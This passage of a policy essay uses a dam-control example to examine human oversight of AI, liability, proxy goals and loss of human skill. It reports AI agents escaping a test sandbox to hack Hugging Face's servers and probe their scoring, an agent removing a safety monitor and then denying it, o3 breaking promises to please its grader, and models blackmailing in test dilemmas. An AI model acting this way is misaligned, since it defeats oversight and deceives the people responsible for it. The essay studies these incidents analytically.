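| Limit on permitted actions | A device blocks releases too large for the town | Disasters people can describe in advance | It may block what an emergency requires |
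| Automatic stop | A fixed rule takes over if the lake rises unexpectedly fast | Environments with a safe fallback | Stopping can itself be dangerous |
| Reversible steps | The gates open in stages, an hour apart | Effects that appear quickly | Nobody can recall released water |

Limits are the strongest protection against a known disaster. In the flood example, the software's errors would do as much damage as 249 ordinary errors per 1,000 decisions, and the engineer's approval would reduce this to about 197. A device that reliably blocked the flood would reduce it to about 50 without any review. With the device in place, her approval would again do more harm than good. But limits work only for dangers that someone has thought of, and the building managers in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials struggled to list every rule in advance.

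Audits are good at showing that a system has become worse. If the software's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the chance that a random sample of 50 decisions included at least one error would rise from 39% to 92%. But the same sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular bad decision.

Automatic stops suit some environments better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A stock exchange can pause trading while people work out what happened, but a river keeps flowing when the system controlling it stops. Reversible steps give people more time, since a reviewer who notices an error an hour later can still correct it.

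Institutions can also combine designs, for example by reviewing only the hardest decisions. Rajpurkar proposes that AI handle the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. Suppose the dam's software is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on the 10% of decisions it is least sure about. Reviewing only those decisions would raise overall accuracy by 0.85 percentage points, while reviewing every decision would lower it by 2.75.

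Whether human approval helps depends on whether the software can flag its uncertain decisions and whether people can improve them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where an AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but did not clearly improve it where the AI was wrong. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

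These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's decision not to rely on human approval of every action. But they also strengthen the delegation view, because an institution may now remove human approvers to improve its decisions as well as to save money. The law may still require an approver, but this requirement doesn't make her judgments accurate. People could give up choosing individual gate settings and still control whether the town stays dry, but they would need to understand the dam well enough to set the limits, which gets harder if they lose their skills from lack of practice.

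### How to tell whether oversight keeps pace

An institution could measure s, r and f each time it adopted a better model, and compare the reviewers' ratio, sr/f, with the model's odds of being right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong. Planting such cases in ordinary work would also let the institution measure s, and about 100 would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. A system that is 99% accurate would take about 10,000 decisions to produce 100 errors naturally.

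Human reviewers could get poor results even if they are capable of the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as detecting a signal, which requires having the right information at the right time and being able to notice the signal. Reviewers also need the power to intervene, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the machine should not harm their careers. An institution should fix these conditions before concluding that its reviewers can no longer do the job.

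A serious limitation of planted errors is that people can plant only the kinds they already recognise. A system that plans better than its reviewers may make mistakes that none of them would notice, so reviewers could catch most planted errors and still miss most real ones. To find out whether human approval helps, the institution could randomly assign some decisions to the machine alone, within fixed limits, and others to the machine with human approval, then compare the total damage, including damage from delays.

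Approval's effect on rare disasters would still be hard to measure. Showing that it cut floods from one in 1,000 decisions to 0.6 in 1,000 would take roughly 78,000 decisions under each arrangement, which is feasible only in a simulator. Oversight would be keeping up with the models if reviewers kept reducing the damage as the models improved. If reviewers still caught planted errors but no longer reduced the damage, approval would have become a formality, and people's control would depend on the limits, stops and reversible steps around the machine.

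## Who answers for a machine's decision

An institution that keeps a human approver only because the law requires one will usually still expect that person to answer for the result. Suppose the dam's software opens the gates too far one night, an engineer approves the setting, and the water drowns a farmer's cattle. To ask who is responsible is to ask at least four things:

- Who caused the loss? The software chose the setting and the engineer approved it.
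- Who could have prevented it? The engineer could have refused, if she had noticed the error. The developer could have trained the software on more storms, and the board could have bought a device that blocks large releases.
- Who can explain it? Perhaps nobody. The developer can describe the training but may not know why the software chose that setting on that night.
- Who is liable, meaning who has to pay or face punishment? The law decides this, and it can choose someone who did nothing wrong. An employer, for example, usually pays for harm that its staff do at work.

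Someone can be liable for a machine's decision without being able to explain it, but a claim can still fail for lack of an explanation. A person who sues over a badly designed product often has to identify the flaw and a workable alternative. The National Law Review points out that this requirement suits generative AI poorly, because often nobody knows precisely why a system made a particular choice.

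People can also exercise legal power using a tool they can't explain. Some American judges consult COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes how Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS even though it acknowledged that the software was opaque.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict its behavior well enough and control it. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator meets this condition. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change while it is in use, so sometimes neither meets it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody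 is responsible for some of what they do.

One reply is that designers, deployers and owners can always be held to account. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that complex technology doesn't make a responsibility gap inevitable, and that whether one appears depends on what people decide about responsibility. The dam example supports this. The board can't foresee which gate setting will be wrong, but if the software makes 1,000 settings a week and is 99% accurate, the board can foresee about ten wrong ones. Similarly, the law has long held tiger owners liable for injuries even if they could not have known that the tiger would attack that day.

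This reply works well for compensation but less well for blame. Most people would not think a board guilty of killing cattle because it bought software with a good record. When dozens of people each made a small and sensible contribution, nobody may deserve much blame. "Always" is also too strong, because the developer may have gone out of business, or the damage may be more than anyone responsible can pay.

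### Blame for the nearest person

People are sometimes too quick to blame a machine's human operator for a failure the operator had little real control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She described how the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

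One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash. They also found that Uber had done too little to counter people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Vasquez had some control, so she was only partly a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for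 a failure they had little power to prevent. But only she was held criminally responsible, though Uber could also have prevented the death.

The dam's engineer could easily end up in the same position. If she can catch only half of the software's errors, her signature on a gate setting is much weaker evidence of her control over it than a court or a newspaper might assume.

### Overruling a machine that is usually right

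As the software becomes more accurate, the operator's decisions to override it become harder to defend. If it is 99% accurate and she still overrides 5% of its right decisions, about 91% of her overrides will be mistakes. If one of those mistakes floods a farm, the farmer's lawyer can show that she rejected advice from a system far more reliable than she is.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people judge professionals this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults act as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. When an AI system recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's risk. Real juries hear far more evidence than these participants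 did, but a cautious doctor could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the machine is safer.

An institution that refuses to use the machine may also be taking a legal risk. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* liable for a barge lost in a storm. They had not given the tug a working radio, so the crew missed the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A water agency that ignored much better flood software could be held liable for the same reason.

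Suppose the engineer follows the software, and its mistake floods the farm. She can say that its judgment is generally better than hers. The developer can say that the software was as accurate as advertised, and the board can say that floods are rarer than they used to be. None of them chose to flood the farm, and all three claims may be true.

The board still chose the software, though, and accepted about ten errors in every 1,000 decisions when it did. It can answer for whether that was wise and whether it should have added a device to block dangerous releases. Holding the board responsible for these choices seems the best approach as machines improve, but the board could then give the farmer only a defense of its policy, not a reason for what happened that night. The case for holding it responsible would also weaken on the delegation view, because the board might eventually choose its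 software on the advice of other software.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the water supply. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. The institution must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

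The Act treats overseers as people who need time and training, so it gives them some protection from being blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. But regulators enforce it mainly through fines, and it doesn't say who must compensate the farmer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, limits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Firms can make such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and usually have to let the person ask for a human to step in. A firm could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It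 ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on whether anyone really exercised judgment, and an institution needs to know much the same thing before it blames the person who approved a decision.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a company's attempt to pass responsibility to its machine. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind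 other courts, and the case was easy because anyone could see that the chatbot was wrong by checking the airline's website, which isn't possible with a ten-year business strategy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. This is close to the tampering that Christiano worried about, although learning how a test works does not go as far as falsifying the result.

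That August, a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for answers, according to City & State PA (2026). California had also opened a formal investigation, and it subpoenaed the company in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, because it allegedly misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and of public nuisance, a claim governments use against conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from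 the risky ones.

The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details.

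OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

California's theory would avoid the responsibility gap if the court accepted it. The state has to show what OpenAI knew, what it told the public and what danger it created, but not why any agent acted as it did or which engineer was to blame. The dates of the losses of control included in the figure of 80 will matter, because only those before the attack could have warned OpenAI about it. OpenAI's reply may also work against it, because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The owners of the *T.J. Hooper* gained nothing from pointing out that most other tugs had no radio either.

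These are still allegations, and public nuisance claims against companies have a mixed record. In 2019, paint makers agreed to pay $305 million to settle a claim over lead paint in California, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a claim against an opioid maker. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the legal theories in earlier suits over harm to ChatGPT users "untested".

### The strike on the school in Minab

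On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, though other counts differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also reports that the head of US Central Command conceded in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. There is little doubt that US forces carried out the strike.

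The legal findings are more contested. The investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). A criminal court would require a higher standard of proof. The investigators also concluded that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks they could have made a more convincing case. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

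Information about AI's role in the strike comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. The US military used Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. According to Bloomberg's sources, military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Maven included it among its recommended targets, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

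Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true even if Bloomberg's account is right, since software can correctly process a record ten years out of date. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final call, though he had no published findings to go on.

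Having a human make the final decision would settle less about responsibility than these statements suggest. If an officer had only minutes to review each target and saw a record that listed the school as a base, the officer had the authority to prevent the strike but little chance of doing so. The people who left the record unchanged, cut the specialists or set the pace of the strikes may have had more control. A person working from the same record might have made the same mistake without AI, so the strike is weak evidence about what happens when machines decide better than people. It is better evidence of how speed can remove the checks that make human approval useful.

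### What the United States and China have said

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two years later, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), noted that no written statement contained that agreement. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

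Neither version defines what the human has to do. If Petraeus is right, the Minab strike met the standard that Bessent described, because a person was involved. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, a phrase that is also open to interpretation. A more useful agreement would specify how long a reviewer has for each target, what information the reviewer must see and who records the reasons for each decision.

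### Strict liability, insurance, named officers and incident reports

Under strict liability, someone pays for the harm whether or not anyone can prove fault. This would deal with the problem of explanation, because the farmer would have to show only that the software's decision caused the loss. It would also encourage prevention. Suppose a $300,000 device would cut the chance of a $50 million flood by one percentage point, reducing expected damage by $500,000. An agency that always pays for floods would buy the device, but one that expects victims to prove fault only half the time would not, because it would save just $250,000 in claims. Edelman expected firms to stop AI systems from cheating because cheating would hurt the firm, and strict liability would extend that incentive to harm to other people.

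New EU rules on product liability move in this direction for products sold after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, require no proof of negligence, and let courts presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. But they don't cover property used only for business, so they wouldn't help the farmer.

Strict liability could also discourage people from using better machines. Software might cause three floods where human operators would have caused ten. If its owner must pay for all three, while the owners of human-run dams pay only when someone proves negligence, the owner of the safer dam may pay more. The solution is to apply the same liability rule to both kinds of dam.

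Insurance addresses the risk that the liable party can't pay. An insurer can also charge careless owners more, or require tests before it covers them. To do this, insurers need a record of past losses, which barely exists for AI agents. A single faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI. The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. Under a law first passed in 1957, it requires plants to carry insurance, shares larger losses among all the operators and caps their total liability. The cap makes the risk insurable but leaves the public to bear any losses above it.

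Naming a responsible officer would help when nobody seems to have made the decision. British banks already do this, and in 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. They fined him for failing to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly, so they didn't have to show that he caused the fault. In the United States, the Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm it attributes to ChatGPT, but it has to argue this in court because no rule had assigned him the duty in advance.

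The Stimson Center wants an identifiable person to review every life-altering decision that AI makes for the government, and to record the reasons. This would give people something to challenge, which defendants assessed by COMPAS largely lack. But a clerk who reviews hundreds of cases a day from a very accurate system would be likely to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. It would usually be fairer to hold an officer responsible for the whole system, and to give that officer the power and budget to switch it off.

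The other remedies depend on incident reporting, though reporting itself neither compensates nor punishes anyone. Insurers need to know how often systems fail, and courts need to know what a company had already seen go wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. One clause of the California law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that harms only computers would have to qualify under another clause. If the state's figure of more than 80 losses of control is right, a broader definition could have revealed many of them without a subpoena.

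Liability and insurance would do little about a case like Minab, because American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat. Reporting and naming the responsible officers could still help. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, notes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule could stop the next strike from relying on the same records before anyone had determined whether the software or the officer was at fault.

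## Whose goals the outcomes serve, and whether decisions can be taken back

A rule that forces a pause after grave harm doesn't help if nobody notices the harm. A planner can do damage gradually by succeeding at a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. The water agency might judge its software by power sales because meters record them every hour, while problems on the farms become visible only at harvest.

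### Why a better planner makes the goal matter more

Suppose the agency has ten units of water and gives a units to its turbines and b to the farms. People in the valley value the result at √a + √b, so the first unit for either use is worth more than the last. The software's proxy goal counts only √a.

| Division of the water | a | b | Proxy goal, √a | Value to people, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
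| Even split | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Weak optimiser | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.74 | 4.32 |
| Perfect optimiser | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The valley's result is about 3% below the best possible with the weak optimiser and 29% below with the perfect one. If the goal had counted the farms too, the perfect optimiser would have found the even split. Greater skill therefore increases both the benefit of a good goal and the harm from a bad one.

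The harm can also come late. If the turbines start with one unit of water and the farms with nine, the value to people is 4. Moving water to the turbines raises that value to 4.47 at the even split, but it falls back to 4 by the time the turbines have nine units, and moving the tenth lowers it by another 0.84. An agency that checked only the early results would conclude that its proxy goal was working well.

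Proxy goals are much older than AI. The gate operator who earns a bonus for power sold has one, but he gets tired, knows some of the farmers and worries about lawsuits, so he pursues a bad target less thoroughly than a machine might.

### The general result and its remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the planner's goal counts only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The planner keeps going until it has achieved as much of its goal as possible.

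The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every attribute the goal left out ends up at its lowest possible value, as the farms' water did. That need not be a catastrophe. The farms' water can't fall below zero, so the valley still has 3.16.

The second theorem sets two conditions for unlimited loss. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The planner then eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. Suppose the farms can go into debt by pumping groundwater, and having x units of either good does 2^(−x) units of harm. With ten units in total, an even split does about 0.06 units of harm, and leaving the farms with nothing does about 1. A groundwater debt of ten units, which gives the turbines twenty, does about 1,024.

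Both theorems assume that nobody changes the goal or limits what the planner can do. Real boards revise their goals, and laws cap how much water an agency can take. The theorems give a good reason not to leave a capable planner unsupervised with a fixed goal, but they don't predict what will happen to an agency that supervises one.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the planner keep everything its goal omits at its present level, so that any gain in the goal is a real gain. At the dam, this would protect the farms, but it would also stop the software from improving a bad split if all ten units were already in use. Someone also has to know what the goal left out, which they admit is difficult when the list is long and partly unknown.

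The other remedy is to update the goal often, so that it always covers whatever people would gain most from at that moment. This works only if the planner wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. If the turbines started with one unit of water and the farms with nine, a board that met after every unit moved would stop at the even split. If the software moved nine units between meetings, the board would find the farms already dry. If the planner might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

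In the model, combining the remedies leads to the best possible state under some further assumptions. But people can update the goal only if the planner lets them, and Carlsmith's argument about power gives reasons to doubt that a capable planner with the wrong goal would.

### What current systems seem to aim for

A language model's goal is harder to identify than √a. Developers can describe what they want in ordinary words, and a model that knows about farms could take farms into account even if its instructions mention only power. But in reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores the model's work, and the score is a proxy for what the developer wants. One model might learn to do what the developer intends, and another might learn to do whatever scores well. Both would behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

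Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

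| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the developer's too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please graders, users or company leaders, and the method correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

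Believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make the later version of o3 less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise most of the time, so its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to score well. In 14 other coding tests on trivial style questions, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to side more with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between users and company leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

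Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested, and released models do get safety training. They doubt that this training would reliably solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct. Their test also can't show whether a model treats reward as an end in itself or as a means to some other goal. Cotra's argument about training doesn't settle that question either.

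Anthropic's research gives more hope that developers can train values that carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for the good behavior, the rate fell to about 3%.

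In the next experiment, the model was trained on conversations much less like the test, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well as the best set of dilemmas resembling the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a separate audit of its behavior. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

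Training a model on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test was less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical final training can end up with different values, depending on which statement of principles they were trained on first.

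These were mostly small experiments on older models. A model optimizing for its grader's approval could also learn to give admirable reasons. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Who writes the goals

AI companies write most of the guidance on what their models should value. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on Claude's intended character, though Anthropic admits that Claude's behavior may not always match it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the document. Carlsmith also estimated the risk of power-seeking AI. The credited authors include "several Claude models", and the acknowledgements list Anthropic staff and outside reviewers.

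OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

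If the water agency built its software on an OpenAI model, the agency would be the developer, the gate operator would be the user, and the farmer would be neither. The farmer's interests would count only if OpenAI's rules on minimising harm covered them, the agency's instructions mentioned them or the law required it.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how far a model should judge for itself what is good. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out what people may have overlooked,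 then leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz contrasts these rules for how to act with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution, and objects that OpenAI treated an instruction to love humanity as a matter of style and removed it.

At the dam, OpenAI's approach would protect the board's control but do little for the farmer if the board cared only about power sales. A model that itself cared more about the farmer might object, but then a few people at an AI company would have influenced how much the farms' water matters, and the farmer would still have no say.

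Both companies have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model, and in 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some of the Spec in response. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published the October version, it also invited the public to say where they disagreed. But the companies decide whether to act on the answers. Elected governments set minimum standards for car brakes without a public vote on the design, but most countries have no such standard for what an AI model should value.

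The documents also have less effect than their authors intend. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Constantin, the company disclosed a week before publishing the new version that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Losing the skill to take over

If people dislike the results, they can correct the system's goal or go back to making the decision themselves. Taking the decision back requires someone who can still make it well.

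The best-known evidence that people lose this skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce.

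But the study compared results over time and did not randomise AI use, so something else may have changed. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before AI arrived. Unless the software made experienced doctors worse even while they were using it, a change in patients or workload probably explains part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have paid less attention without the software, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

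A better study would randomly assign doctors to use AI every day or to work without it one day a week, then test them all without it after a year. Detecting a drop from 28% to 22% would take roughly 800 patients in each group, and more if results varied a lot between doctors.

Some skills last longer than others without practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact despite little recent practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. An engineer at the dam might likewise remember how to move a gate but not how to decide when to move it.

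People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which high-school students in Turkey used a chatbot for mathematics practice. They did much better than other students during practice, but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, which suggests that the tool's design matters a great deal. The result is more worrying for the dam's future engineers than for its present staff.

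### Handing over judgment

People may also stop forming their own judgments. *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For example, a user might ask what to say to a partner and send the answer word for word. Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs and one in 6,000 for actions. But if people had 100 million conversations a day, one in 6,000 would be nearly 17,000 a day. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training a model on those ratings could make the problem worse.

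An AI model classified the conversations, and the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. Someone who asks for a script may have already thought hard about it, and accepting good advice isn't a loss of control. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. But these were self-reports, and people might reasonably check less when they know a tool is good at a task.

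### The cost of taking a decision back

Even an institution that keeps the necessary skills may be unable to use them in practice. If the dam's software is right 99% of the time and the engineers 90%, taking the decisions back would raise errors from 10 to 100 in every 1,000 decisions. The board would have to explain this to the town, and the dam's electricity would cost more than its neighbor's.

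Staying prepared also costs money, so, as with the flood device, an agency that would pay for only part of the damage may cancel regular practice even if the practice would prevent far more damage than it costs. A regulator could solve this by requiring the same practice at every dam, as aviation regulators do with regular simulator training for airline pilots, but this is harder when the competitors are countries.

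People have taken decisions back before:

- In August 2020, England used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic cancelled their exams. It lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government reverted to the teachers' grades.
- A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020 because the public could not adequately check how it worked.
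- The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. It had dropped the subject in the late 1990s.
- The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It began recruiting people for that work again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had lowered quality, but it kept the assistant.

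In each case, people could still do the work. England's teachers had already submitted their grades, so the government could switch to them in days. The switch led to grade inflation, with the share of top grades rising from about 25% the year before to about 38%. These cases are weak evidence about machines that plan better than people, because most of the systems had visibly failed or looked vulnerable. The Dutch case is the most relevant, since the court's objection would have applied even to an accurate system.

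### Signs that people are losing direction

Moon and Boudreaux's metrics track who can make a decision. They need to be combined with measures of whether the results still serve people's goals and whether people could take over.

| Measurement | At the dam | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover drills | Staff run the dam without the software for a day every few months | They need longer to take over or make more errors each year |
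| Outcomes the goal omits | An outside body records farm water and well levels | These fall while the software's score rises |
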